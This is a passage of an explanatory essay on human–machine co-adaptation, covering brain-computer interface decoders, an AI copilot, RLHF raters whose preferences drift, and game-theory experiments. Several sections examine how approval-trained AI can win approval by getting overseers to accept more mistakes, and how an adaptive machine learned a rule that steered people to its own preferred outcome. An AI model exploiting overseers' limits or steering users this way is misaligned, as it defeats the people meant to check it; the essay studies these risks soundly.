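The comparison put the frozen decoder at a disadvantage because T5 switched between the three decoders every few minutes, whereas Ganguly and Carmena's monkeys had practised with one decoder day after day. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the switching may have held back the stabilisation method by disrupting the consolidation of neural activity. The result is good evidence that a decoder needs refitting when signals drift this much, but little evidence of what T5 could have achieved with a stable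 decoder and a month of practice.

They also simulated 60 days of drift, with 200 runs for each method:

| Method in the simulation | Average time per target on day 60 |
|---|---|
| Day-0 weights, with only the cursor speed adjusted | 9.6 seconds |
| Inferred targets, one jump from day 0 to day 60 | 7.9 seconds |
| Inferred targets, refitted every day | 1.5 seconds |
| Known targets, refitted every day | 1.5 seconds |

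Frequent small updates worked because each day's decoder was still good enough to produce a cursor path from which the next update could infer the targets. Stabilisation also improved when the researchers chained it from day to day, but its errors built up and some sessions became uncontrollable. Inferring targets could repair earlier errors. The researchers think this is because the user sees the cursor going wrong and steers it back, which makes the path more informative about the real target. The software can therefore do without labelled targets only because the user keeps correcting the cursor. The simulated user made these corrections by a fixed rule and never learned, so the simulation can't show how a person's learning would interact with daily refits.

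To test the method on ordinary computer use, the researchers used recordings of a second participant, T11, writing emails, browsing the web and reading e-books. They trained decoders on these recordings and tested them on separate sessions with known targets. With less than about 20 minutes of data, the new method generally did better than an older one that relies on what the user selects. More data narrowed the gap to a decoder trained on known targets but didn't close it. T11 never used the resulting decoders himself, so his recordings don't show that the method works in real time outside a set task.

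### An AI copilot takes over part of the steering

A machine can also relieve the user by doing more of the task itself. Johannes Lee and colleagues combined an EEG decoder with an AI copilot that uses a camera to infer what the user is trying to do. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), four people tested it, one of them paralysed from the waist down. They moved a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for at least half a second, and used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions.

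All four were significantly faster with the copilot. The paralysed man moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with it and couldn't complete the task without it. Eduardo Fernández, a biomedical engineer who wasn't an author, reports in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) that the man's cursor control was almost four times better with the copilot.

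Fernández points out that the study had one patient and no control group, and that the tasks weren't modelled on daily life. The missing control group matters less because the participants served as their own comparison. The choice of participants is a bigger limitation. Paralysis from the waist down usually leaves the hands usable, so probably none of the four needed a BCI to move a cursor. In the University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025), a co-author hopes that such a device will let people do daily tasks that now require constant help from carers. Showing that it can would require testing it on those tasks with people who need that help.

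Engineers call this arrangement shared control. A simple version, which needn't be the one Lee's team used, blends two velocities:

$$v=(1-\gamma)v_{\text{user}}+\gamma v_{\text{AI}}$$

The user steers alone when $\gamma=0$, and the AI steers alone when $\gamma=1$. Suppose both velocities have a speed of 1 and the user's decoded direction is 60 degrees off. Steering alone, the user approaches the target at a speed of 0.5. With $\gamma=0.5$, the speed of approach rises to 0.75 if the AI heads straight for the right target. If the AI instead heads for a target in the opposite direction, the speed of approach falls to −0.25, so the cursor moves away from the user's target even though the user is steering roughly the right way.

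As the AI takes over more of the movement, the user's job shifts from steering to choosing a goal. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* describes a system that covers this whole range and reports that greater autonomy can significantly reduce the user's workload without making the task less accurate or efficient. Fernández also expects a copilot to reduce mental effort, and thinks it does this without taking control away from the user. Some users may disagree, since *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier work in which people preferred more control, even though highly autonomous systems can outperform direct control by brain signals.

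### Fitting a language model to its raters

RLHF also makes the machine do the adapting. Developers fit the reward model by choosing scores that make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible:

$$\max_r\sum_i\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A_i)-r(B_i))}}$$

In each comparison $i$, the rater preferred answer $A_i$ and rejected answer $B_i$. The formula has no term for when the rater chose, what they had read before or how earlier versions of the model had shaped their expectations. This standard form therefore models people as a fixed but noisy source of labels.

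Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 80 per cent of the time in March, but only 40 per cent of the time in June, after using the model for three months. If the developers pool equal numbers of ratings from both months, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. The fitted scores put A ahead by

$$r(A)-r(B)=\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx0.41$$

If the model were fitted to the June ratings alone, the gap would be −0.41. The pooled model therefore favours an answer that most raters no longer prefer. Developers can reasonably assume that raters don't change when all the ratings are collected within a few days under the same instructions, but this assumption becomes less safe over repeated rounds. Developers can track the change with fresh ratings, much as recalibration tracks neural drift, but they can't tell from those ratings whether the raters have learned something or have been misled.

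Personalisation addresses differences between users. If half of a model's users want brief answers and half want detailed ones, pooled ratings show no preference. A developer can fit a separate score for each user or have the system store notes on what each one likes, much as an adjustable cockpit accommodates different pilots. Both methods usually still treat each person's preferences as fixed facts for the system to discover. A beginner who asks for every step in January may want only the answer by June, and the stored preference will then be out of date unless the system revises it.

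A machine that adapts to its overseer can save that person considerable work. A doctor can correct a medical summary in ordinary medical language, without first learning which phrases get the right result from the model. If the system stores the correction and applies it properly, the doctor doesn't have to make it again. When many people run into the same fault, one round of retraining can spare them all from learning a workaround.

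### When the user can't produce the signal

Adapting the machine helps only if the recorded signals contain enough information about what the user intends. Madduri and colleagues make this point about EEG, where some new users can't achieve efficient control even with an adaptive decoder, possibly because they can't change the particular brain signals it relies on.

Wilson's simulations show that weak signals can also reduce the training data available to an adaptive decoder. The older method treats whatever the user selects as the intended target. When the researchers weakened the neural signals, the simulated user made fewer selections, so the method had less to learn from and its performance fell sharply. The hidden Markov model held up better because it also learned from movements that never ended in a selection, though it still needed the cursor to go roughly where the user wanted.

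An overseer can be in a similar position. Someone who can't tell which of two mathematical proofs is valid may choose each about half the time. The reward model then gives both proofs the same score, and retraining it on a million more ratings from equally puzzled people won't separate the scores. The overseer needs a better signal to send, perhaps from running a proof checker or consulting a specialist.

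### How much of the control was the user's?

The almost fourfold gain in Lee's study reflects the combined performance of the man and the copilot, so the man's share is uncertain. A copilot that ignored his brain signals and visited all eight targets in turn, stopping for half a second at each, would hit the right one every round if it had enough time. Nothing suggests that Lee's copilot worked like this, but the number of targets hit wouldn't by itself rule it out.

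Researchers can check how much the user contributes by running the copilot with scrambled brain signals. Suppose a user hits three targets a minute alone and 12 with the copilot. If the copilot hits two a minute with scrambled signals, the user's input is essential. If it hits 11, the user is contributing very little. Researchers could also let the user change targets halfway through a movement and measure how soon the cursor follows.

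A person using the arm to get a drink of water may hardly care how the work is divided, as long as they get the drink and can stop the arm when they want to. The division matters much more in oversight, because the overseer's job is to catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose a programmer and an AI assistant together find 90 of 100 faults in some code, and the assistant alone finds 88. The joint score looks good, but the programmer has added only two. To find out whether the programmer is still an effective check, a developer should plant faults that the assistant is known to miss and count how many the programmer finds.

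## The case for designing both sides to adapt together

Both positions so far assume that one of the two learners doesn't change. Engineers who freeze the decoder find that the signals drift, so they have to change it. Those who make the machine adapt often model the person as a fixed source of signals or ratings, but they can't stop the person from learning. A programmer who reviews code with an AI assistant every day will get better at spotting some faults and more careless about others, whatever the developer intended.

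If both sides are going to adapt anyway, an engineer may as well plan for it. Adaptation on both sides also has benefits. In the doctoral thesis *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri (2024) argues that a user's learning produces robust control that carries over to new settings, while a decoder's adaptation fits the interface to the individual and makes up for changing signals.

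Without a plan, the two learners can undo each other's work. Suppose the cursor heads 20 degrees clockwise of where the user wants it to go. The user aims 20 degrees counterclockwise to compensate, and at the same moment the decoder makes the same correction. The cursor is now 20 degrees off on the other side, and if both correct in full again, it returns to the original error. Either correction alone would have removed the error at once, and so would half a correction from each.

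### Monkeys that learned alongside their decoders

The early evidence came from monkeys. Researchers used to assume that a neuron's preferred direction was fixed, and they predicted movements from recordings of animals that never saw the predictions. In *Direct cortical control of 3D neuroprosthetic devices*, Taylor, Tillery and Schwartz (2002) let monkeys watch the decoded movement in real time as they tried to reach targets in a three-dimensional virtual space. The decoder calculated the direction of movement as a population vector, which is the sum of the neurons' preferred directions, each weighted according to that neuron's firing rate.

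The neurons' preferred directions changed once the monkeys were using them to steer the cursor. A decoder that kept the old directions would have misread the neurons' activity, so the software kept re-estimating the directions as the animals practised. With this tracking, the monkeys made long sequences of movements using about 18 neurons, far fewer than researchers had expected them to need. Daily practice made the movements more accurate and improved the neurons' directional tuning. In *The general utility of a neuroprosthetic device under direct cortical control*, Helms Tillery, Taylor and Schwartz then applied the same method to a robotic arm, with a subject who had trained extensively on the cursor. The change of context was considerable, but a demonstration with one subject is weak evidence of how much skill is usually lost in such a move.

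Ganguly and Carmena later found that no stable cortical map formed when they refitted the decoder every day. Orsborn, Moorman and colleagues (2014), in *Closed-Loop Decoder Adaptation Shapes Neural Plasticity for Skillful Neuroprosthetic Control*, instead changed the decoder gradually with the SmoothBatch method, so their monkeys never had to start again with an unrelated decoder. They adapted it at the start to improve the monkeys' control, and again to compensate for changes in the recorded neurons.

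The monkeys improved with practice and retained the skill. The timing of neuron recruitment changed as they learned, and the neural patterns they settled on depended partly on how the decoder had adapted. Orsborn and colleagues also found that the skill became more resistant to interference from the brain networks that control natural movement. That resistance matters to anyone who wants to steer a cursor while moving another part of their body, as T15 did with his head.

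These experiments show that a lasting skill can form while the decoder is changing. They don't show that co-adaptation beats the best possible fixed decoder, which is impossible under the assumptions of Merel and colleagues' proof. But an engineer who can't calculate the best decoder can start with a rough one and improve it without necessarily destroying what the user has learned.

### Taking turns

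One way to keep two learners from overcorrecting is to let only one adapt at a time. The decoder's weights stay fixed for a while as the user practises with it. The software then refits the decoder to what the user is now doing, and the user practises again.

Madduri distinguishes two versions of co-adaptation. When the decoder leads, it makes one change and the user responds many times before the next. When the user leads, the decoder adjusts many times to one strategy before the user tries another. The strategy and decoder they settle on may depend on which one leads.

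Turn-taking can only be approximate when a person is in the loop, because an engineer can freeze the decoder but can't stop the user from learning. In practice the software updates quickly, so the user experiences a decoder that stays the same for a while and then changes abruptly. The engineer has to choose how long to wait between updates and how much to change the decoder each time. A long wait gives the user time to master the decoder, but also to form habits that only compensate for its faults. A short wait fixes those faults sooner but makes practice less worthwhile.

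The decoder can also allow for what the user is about to learn. *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces* (Merel, Fox and colleagues, 2013) models the user and the decoder as two controllers working on the same task. In its simulations, the pair did better when the decoder's update rule accounted for the fact that the user was changing too. In the example of the 20-degree error, such a decoder would leave part of the correction to the user. To do this well with a real person, it would need a reasonable estimate of how quickly that person learns.

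RLHF already alternates in roughly this way. Raters judge a fixed model's answers, and the developers then train a new model. But the raters don't get enough time to adapt if they have to start judging the new model on the day it arrives. A developer could let them use it for a week before counting their ratings, although it would then have to check whether they had become better judges or had only got used to the model's faults.

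### Using the machine to teach

Co-adaptive design can also use the machine's behaviour to guide what the person learns. Hiremath, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Brain computer interface learning for systems based on electrocorticography*, compare this to learning tennis, where a beginner first gets the ball across the court and only later controls where it lands. A BCI can help a beginner steer the cursor and then withdraw the help. Active assistance pushes the cursor towards the target, while passive assistance only limits how far it strays from the ideal path. The aim is to keep the task hard enough to hold the user's interest without making it stressful.

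In Hiremath and colleagues' experience, when the assistance is about as strong as the brain signal, the cursor's movement can confuse users and even slow their learning, presumably because they can no longer tell which part of the movement they caused.

Madduri describes a failed attempt to prepare people to control a cursor with their forearm muscles. The researchers first showed them a circular plot with 64 spikes, one for each electrode, and each spike grew as its electrode's signal got stronger. The researchers expected people to stop making movements that had no effect on the electrodes, but the plot confused them and they performed worse. Teaching methods therefore have to be tested on learners, even when the reasoning behind them seems sound.

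### Fourteen people chase a target

Designers have mostly chosen settings such as the adaptation rate by trial and error. Madduri, Orsborn, Burden and colleagues systematically varied several of these settings in an experiment published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 and described in detail in Madduri's thesis.

The 14 volunteers had an average age of 23 and no known motor disorders. Each wore 64 electrodes on the dominant forearm and used muscle activity to make a cursor follow a target that moved unpredictably. They could choose their own movements. Some used the wrist like a joystick, while others made fists, pointed with a finger or thumb, or waved their hands.

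Every trial lasted five minutes and began with random decoder weights, so participants had little control at first. About every 20 seconds, the software used the most recent 20 seconds of data to find the decoder $\hat D$ with the lowest cost:

$$c(D)=\sum_t\left\lVert Df_t-v_t^{\text{guess}}\right\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert D\rVert^2$$

Here $f_t$ is the list of 64 muscle signals, and $v_t^{\text{guess}}$ is the velocity that would have closed the gap to the target in a single step. The first term penalises steering errors. The second is the sum of the decoder's squared weights multiplied by a penalty $\lambda$, so a high $\lambda$ favours small weights. The software then blended the resulting decoder with the old one, as in SmoothBatch, keeping a share $\rho$ of the old weights.

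The researchers tested two values each of the adaptation rate, the penalty and the starting weights. Participants completed trials with all eight combinations in random order, took a five-minute break and did them all again. The main measure was how much the distance between cursor and target shrank from the first 30 seconds of a trial to the last 30.

| Setting | Values | Effect on tracking error | Other effects |
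|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation rate | Slow ($\rho=0.75$) or fast ($\rho=0.25$) | Error fell significantly more with the slow rate | The estimated encoder changed less with the fast rate |
| Penalty | Low ($\lambda=100$) or high ($\lambda=1{,}000$) | No significant difference | The high penalty led to smaller decoder weights, more user effort and a slower cursor |
| Starting weights | Random positive or random negative | No significant difference | Slight differences in the final pairs of encoder and decoder |

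### Why the fast decoder did worse

Each update moved the decoder a quarter of the way to the new fit at the slow rate and three quarters of the way at the fast rate. If the best fit had stayed the same throughout, 42 per cent of the random starting decoder would have remained after three slow updates, compared with less than 2 per cent after three fast ones. Participants did worse with the fast decoder, even though replacing the random start sooner seems like a big advantage in a trial of only five minutes.

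Slower isn't always better, though. Only the fast rate harmed control, and in pilot tests the researchers found no significant difference between the slow rate and a middle rate that moved the decoder halfway.

One explanation is that the fast decoder changed too quickly for people to learn it. Orange presents this as the finding, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Another explanation, suggested by Madduri, is that a slow decoder is less affected by random fluctuations in muscle activity and temporary changes in effort. Twenty seconds of data contain plenty of both, and a decoder that moves three quarters of the way to each new fit absorbs most of their effect. That would harm control even if the user never learned anything.

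The two explanations call for different remedies. If noise is the problem, the decoder needs more data for each update, but if the person can't keep up, they need more time between updates. An AI developer faces the same choice when a system that stores users' corrections starts to behave erratically. The system may be changing too much in response to single corrections, or it may be changing again before its users have worked out what the last change did.

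Fast adaptation can also work well, as it did in T15's first session. Madduri acknowledges that many of the best adaptive systems for implanted electrodes change rapidly, and suggests that their more experienced users may learn at a different pace from the volunteers in Washington. The team has since tried adjusting the adaptation rate during use. It is still unclear whether the rate should rise or fall as the user improves, since faster adaptation might reach a good fit sooner, but slower adaptation would let the user get better at using the current decoder.

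The experiment varied the size of each update but not the time between updates, so its result doesn't apply directly to a language model that changes completely every few months and stays the same in between. An assistant that revises its stored notes or permissions after every few interactions is a closer match to the experiment.

### The same accuracy for more effort

The penalty had no significant effect on tracking error, but it changed how much of the work the participants did. A decoder with small weights is like a mouse with low sensitivity, because the hand has to do more to move the cursor the same distance. With the high penalty, the decoder's weights shrank and the participants' effort rose. A game-theoretic model that the team published in 2021 had predicted the direction of both effects.

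"Effort" here means the size of the estimated encoder, which is roughly how much muscle activity a person produced in response to a given situation on the screen, not how tired they were. People also differed in how they responded to the change in penalty. When the decoder became more sensitive, some relaxed and kept the cursor at a similar speed, some worked as hard as before and let it go faster, and others did a bit of both.

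Designers could use this to make a rehabilitation decoder that encourages patients to activate a muscle more strongly, or an everyday decoder that saves them energy. Gillam reports that the project's funders included the research arm of Meta, whose Neural Band reads muscle signals at the wrist.

The result also gives a reason not to judge a shared task only by its outcome. Suppose an AI agent starts sending shorter requests for approval, and its overseers then spend twice as long finding out what each request involves. The number of harmful actions they approve may not change, so a developer who looks only at that number would miss the extra work.

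### Two users, one estimate

The finding that users changed less with the fast decoder depends on the estimated encoder, so Waggoner's objection applies to it directly. The Washington team fitted its linear rule to 20 seconds of data at a time, using eight numbers to describe the target's position and velocity and the cursor's error in each. The fitted rule could reproduce much of the cursor's movement, but a rule can do that without being the one the person followed.

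Waggoner's proof compares two systems. In System A, the user never changes and always responds to the situation $x_t$ with the muscle signals

$$u_t=E^*x_t$$

In System B, the user's rule keeps changing by an amount $\Delta_t$:

$$u_t=(E^*+\Delta_t)x_t$$

The changes are chosen so that, within each window, they satisfy

$$\sum_t\Delta_t x_tx_t^{\mathsf T}=0$$

Linear regression calculates its estimate from two sums over the window, $\sum_t u_tx_t^{\mathsf T}$ and $\sum_t x_tx_t^{\mathsf T}$. Under this condition, the changes drop out of the first sum, so the estimate for both users is $E^*$.

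A small example shows how this works. Suppose there is one muscle, the situation is a single number, and $E^*=3$. The number is 1 at one moment and 2 at the next. User A produces signals of 3 and 6. User B first multiplies the number by 3.4 and then by 2.9, producing 3.4 and 5.8. The estimates are

$$\frac{1\times3+2\times6}{1^2+2^2}=3 \qquad \frac{1\times3.4+2\times5.8}{1^2+2^2}=3$$

Exact cancellation is unlikely in a real person, but partial cancellation is quite plausible. Some participants reported trying different strategies. If someone made fists for ten seconds and then used the wrist as a joystick, a single estimate covering both periods would describe neither strategy. Participants who seemed to change little with the fast decoder may therefore have been switching strategies too often for the estimate to show it.

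The proof does less to weaken the claim that people adapted at all. Both of its users produce an estimate that never changes, but the estimates in Washington did change. Explaining those changes without adaptation requires a user who stays the same while the estimate changes. Waggoner's point about changed circumstances allows for such a user, but neither system in the proof includes one.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the estimate, because the researchers measured tracking error and cursor speed directly. Participants had lower error in the second block than in the first, both halfway through the trials and at the end, although the settings were the same. The decoder began every trial with random weights and so kept nothing from the first block, which means the improvement probably came from the participants. They seem to have learned something useful with many decoders, perhaps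 how to produce muscle signals that were easier to tell apart.

The random changes that Waggoner proposes as a remedy are probes added to the decoder:

$$\tilde D_t=D_t+\delta_t$$

Unlike the decoder's ordinary updates, the probe $\delta_t$ is random noise that doesn't depend on anything the user has done. Researchers can therefore observe how the user behaves as the probes randomly vary the situation, and check whether the same rule still describes the responses later. The probes have to be large enough to have a measurable effect but small enough to leave the user in control.

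Waggoner also suggests two alternatives. Researchers could assume a more restricted model of how users learn, which would leave fewer explanations for the same data. They could also run longer experiments with fewer resets, to distinguish brief adjustments from lasting ones.

A developer could test overseers in a similar way by randomly mixing a fixed set of old outputs into the work they review before and after an update. If the overseers correct these outputs less often after the update, they must have changed, because the outputs are the same. The set would have to be large enough that people didn't recognise individual items.

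### Alignment in both directions

Some AI researchers have reached a similar view without starting from neural interfaces. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 400 papers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend or value. They argue that researchers often treat alignment as a static, one-way task in which the AI has to match what people want. But what people want may change as they use AI, so a system that matched it at first may not later. People also need to understand a system well enough to notice when it is behaving dangerously and stop it.

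They therefore divide alignment into two connected processes. "Aligning AI to humans" means building people's requirements into a system through training, steering and customisation. "Aligning humans to AI" means helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI.

The second phrase covers changes that have very different effects on oversight. Overseers can check a model better once they learn where it tends to fail, but they can hardly check it if they come to prefer whatever it produces, even though they then agree with it perfectly. Shen and colleagues recognise part of this problem. Comparing possible goals for alignment, they warn that preferences are an unreliable guide to what people really want because preferences adapt, and they choose human values as the goal instead.

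But values can also change, which Shen and colleagues count as one reason for a two-way approach. A developer would need a way to tell whether an overseer had changed their mind for good reasons or had been worn down. Research on neural interfaces is little help here, because the target in a cursor task doesn't change as the person gets used to the decoder.

### An experiment with a simulated human

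In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (2025) tried to show that two-way adaptation works better than one-way adaptation. In their main task, an AI had to find its way to a goal on an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles. It could see only the nine squares around it. Its partner saw the whole map and sent short messages, such as a compass direction or a number from one to four. The pair had 80 steps to reach the goal.

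Both sides could learn, but the training set a limit on how far each could move from where it had started:

$$\lambda_A\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_A\Vert\pi_A^0)-\tau_A\right]_+ +\lambda_H\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_H\Vert\pi_H^0)-\tau_H\right]_+$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the AI's current policy and $\pi_A^0$ is its original one, while $\pi_H$ and $\pi_H^0$ are the same for its partner. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how different two sets of probabilities are. Each side has a budget, $\tau$, and the square brackets with a plus sign mean that the penalty applies only when the side's divergence exceeds that budget. Suppose the partner used to send "north" and "east" equally often in some situation, and now sends "north" 90 per cent of the time. The divergence is about 0.37, so a budget of 0.5 would allow the change and a budget of 0.3 would penalise it. Each side's weight,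 $\lambda_A$ or $\lambda_H$, rises while that side is over its budget and falls while it is under.

After each batch of games, the software also updated the parts of the system in turn, first the partner, then the AI and then the others, holding the rest fixed each time. The co-adapting pair reached the goal in 85.5 per cent of games, compared with 70.3 per cent for a baseline in which only the AI adapted. It also took fewer steps, averaging 53.8 against 59.7.

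But the human partner was simulated by a neural network, which the researchers trained on the same task as the AI and programmed to make occasional mistakes in its messages. It couldn't get tired, lose interest or decide to go somewhere else. The experiment therefore shows that two programs can do well when they learn together, but not that people would adapt in the same way or find the effort worthwhile.

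The limit on the human side also worked only because the human was a program. Li and Song could add a penalty for changing too much to the partner's training, but nobody can add one to a real overseer's learning. A developer can instead limit how much the AI changes and then measure how much its overseers have had to change in response.

The comparison does not isolate the benefit of two-way adaptation either. The baseline also lacked the system for learning new messages, the component that matched the two sides' internal representations, and an instructor that guided the partner. Any of these could account for some of the 15-point difference.

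Li and Song also tested 15 variants of their system, which might have shown what mattered most. The variants reached the goal in only 3 to 16 per cent of games, which is hard to reconcile with 85.5 per cent for the main system. The success rate was 15.6 per cent with loose budgets and 6.3 per cent with tight ones. But all the success rates in this comparison are multiples of one thirty-second, which suggests that each may come from as few as 32 games, in which case the difference between loose and tight budgets would be three games.

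A more informative experiment would give the map to real people and use the same messages and instructor for every pair. The AI would keep learning with half the participants and stay fixed with the rest. Researchers could then compare how often the pairs reached the goal and how long people took to learn to work with each version of the AI.

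## When the machine's goal differs from the human's

Most of the experiments so far gave both learners the same goal. Li and Song's two programs had to reach the same square on a grid, and the cursor decoders adapted towards the software's estimate of the user's target. Co-adaptation looks riskier when the goals differ. A machine that learns from a person's responses can learn which of its behaviours produce responses that serve its objective. The person is adapting too, and may make the best available choice every time but still end up with the outcome that best serves the machine's objective.

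This can happen without any intention to manipulate or any carelessness on the person's part. Researchers at the University of Washington produced it with a computer mouse, a black bar on a screen and two short formulas.

### What a two-learner model takes for granted

In *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, De Santis (2021) writes that mathematical models of two learners share three assumptions: that the modeller knows what the user intends, that the task has a defined and accessible goal, and that the user and the interface are independent agents that work together. De Santis objects mainly to the first two, because many interfaces have no access to the user's goal.

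All three are doubtful when an overseer can't fully check the work. Suppose someone has ten minutes to review an AI system's changes to a payroll program. The developer sees an approval but can't tell whether the overseer found the code sound or ran out of time without noticing a problem. The goal, that everyone gets the right pay, is easy to state, but testing it would mean trying every combination of hours, tax codes and absences. And if the developer trains the system to win approval, the two sides work together only as far as the overseer can tell good code from bad.

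Let $c$ be the share of outputs that are correct, $a$ the share of correct outputs that the overseer approves, and $f$ the share of wrong outputs that the overseer approves. The approval rate is then

$$A = ca+(1-c)f$$

If $c=0.5$, $a=0.8$ and $f=0.3$, the overseer approves 55 per cent of outputs. Raising the share of correct outputs to 0.6 lifts approval to 60 per cent. Raising $f$ to 0.4 instead, so that the overseer approves more of the mistakes, also lifts approval to 60 per cent. A training process based only on approvals can't distinguish between these two changes.

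De Santis avoids the need for a known goal by designing an interface that adapts without using any information about the task. It adapts to the movements the user makes most, so that as much of the user's signal as possible reaches the device. This makes sense for a cursor, because the user can see where it goes and steer accordingly. But an overseer could have just as much influence over an AI system and still push it in the wrong direction.

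### Three kinds of equilibrium

Game theory can model the human and the machine without assuming they share a goal. Each player tries to minimize its own cost function, which depends on both players' actions.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own action, but the result can still be bad for both. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) had pairs of people play movement versions of games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. The pairs mostly ended up at Nash equilibria. People who played both roles themselves, using both hands, found cooperative solutions.

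In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player leads and the other follows. The leader chooses an action knowing that the follower will respond with whatever is best for the follower. Anticipating this response usually helps the leader.

A reverse Stackelberg equilibrium gives the leader more power, because the leader commits to a rule for responding to the follower's action, rather than committing to a single action. For example, staff decide how hard they work, but their employer can choose a bonus scheme under which they do best by working as hard as the employer would like.

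### A bar that people tried to shrink

In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) tested which of these outcomes people reach with a learning machine. They recruited a different group of 20 people online for each of three main experiments. Each session took 10 to 14 minutes.

Participants moved a mouse or a finger sideways to choose a number $h$ between −1 and 1. The machine chose its own number, $m$, which they couldn't see. What they saw was a bar whose height showed their cost, and the instructions told them to keep it as small as possible. The cost for the human was

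$$c_H=\tfrac12h^2+\tfrac7{30}m^2-\tfrac13hm+\tfrac2{15}h-\tfrac{22}{75}m+\tfrac{12}{125}$$

and the cost for the machine was

$$c_M=\tfrac12m^2+h^2-hm$$

The researchers chose these formulas so that the goals were neither the same nor directly opposed, and so that each kind of equilibrium fell in a different place. To find the machine's best response to a given $h$, hold $h$ still and ask how the machine's cost changes with $m$:

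$$\frac{\partial c_M}{\partial m}=m-h$$

This is zero when $m=h$, so the machine does best by copying the person. The same calculation for the human gives $h=\tfrac13m-\tfrac2{15}$. Both conditions hold only at $h=m=-0.2$, which is the Nash equilibrium. Putting the other predicted outcomes into the formulas gives these costs:

| Outcome | $h$ | $m$ | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
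| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, human leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Prediction for the second experiment | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, machine leading | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Human's ideal | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

### A quick machine lets the human lead

In the first experiment, the machine adjusted its action 60 times a second by gradient descent, which means stepping in whichever direction lowers the cost:

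$$m_{\text{new}}=m-\alpha(m-h)$$

The adaptation rate $\alpha$ took seven values. At 0, the machine stayed at −0.2 throughout, and at 1 it copied the person's action immediately. Each participant played at every rate twice, in random order, for 40 seconds at a time.

When the machine stayed still, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the Nash equilibrium. As it adapted faster, their choices moved towards the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, and at the fastest rate they were statistically indistinguishable from it. The human's cost fell, while the machine's cost, according to the formulas, is the same at both equilibria.

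The reason is that a machine that reacts at once lets people discover by trial and error that it will follow them, and they can then lead it to a position where their own cost is lower. Suppose both players are at −0.2 and the person moves to −0.1. If the machine stays put, the person's cost rises from 0.144 to 0.149, so they go back. If the machine follows to −0.1, the person's cost falls to 0.116, so they keep going.

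This result is compatible with the muscle experiment, in which people did worse with a fast decoder, because "fast" meant different things in the two experiments. The muscle decoder's weights changed quickly, so the rule linking signals to movement kept shifting. Here the fastest machine followed one rule, $m=h$, for the whole trial, so in that respect it was more like a fixed decoder.

Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, found the same effect of speed in games where one or both players controlled two numbers. When they gave 30 people a more informative display, a grid of 49 dots shaded to show the cost of nearby actions, outcomes moved back towards the Nash equilibrium. The shading was calculated as if the machine's action would stay fixed, so it left out the reaction that people needed to exploit. This is probably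 why people did worse with the extra information.

### A machine that learned which rule to follow

In the other two experiments, the machine adjusted its policy, the rule $m=Lh$ for responding to the person. The slope $L$ determined how strongly the machine's action $m$ followed the person's action $h$. At first $L$ was 1, so the machine copied the person.

In the second experiment, the machine played pairs of 20-second trials with the same slope, adding a small constant to its action in one of them. It used the difference between the two trials to estimate how people reacted to a change in its action. Someone facing $m=h$ should lower their action by 0.2 for every unit the machine raises its own. The machine then switched to the slope that would be best if people kept reacting that way, which was about 1.17 after the first round. But a new slope changes how people react, so the machine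 had to measure again, and it repeated the process ten times.

The slope should settle at about 1.35, where each side's expectation of how the other reacts is correct. Game theorists call this a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. By the end, the slopes weren't significantly different from the prediction, though the actions fell a little short of the predicted values. The human gained, and the machine lost because it kept choosing the rule that would have been best if the person's reactions hadn't changed.

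The third machine used one slope for 20 seconds and a slightly different one for the next 20, compared its own cost in the two trials, and moved the slope in the direction that lowered it. It didn't estimate people's reactions. People had time to respond in each trial, so the comparison already included their response. Over ten rounds, people's actions moved from about 0.2 to near 0, the machine's ideal point.

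The formulas show how a slope can hold someone there. At zero, moving right raises the person's cost at a rate of $\tfrac2{15}$. The machine follows by $L$ times as much, which lowers the person's cost at a rate of $\tfrac{22}{75}L$. The two effects cancel when

$$L=\frac{2/15}{22/75}=\frac5{11}\approx0.45$$

The person would gain by moving right if the slope were steeper and by moving left if it were shallower. At a slope of 0.45, they do best by staying where the machine's cost is lowest. They see the true height of the bar and make the right choice under a rule that the machine selected for its own benefit.

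Chasnov and colleagues found no significant difference between people's final actions and the machine's ideal (t = 2.1, P = 0.07), but the test may have been weak. Those figures fit about ten measurements better than the stated 20. With 20, the P value would have been close to 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. Still, people's actions clearly moved toward the machine's ideal overall, and the machine also steered people to its ideal in follow-up experiments with a different starting rule, other ideal points and differently shaped cost functions.

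People lost out compared with a machine that copied them, but not compared with one that never moved. In theory, the human's cost rises by a fifth, from 0.080 to 0.096, as the machine changes its rule, but it remains well below the 0.144 of the Nash equilibrium.

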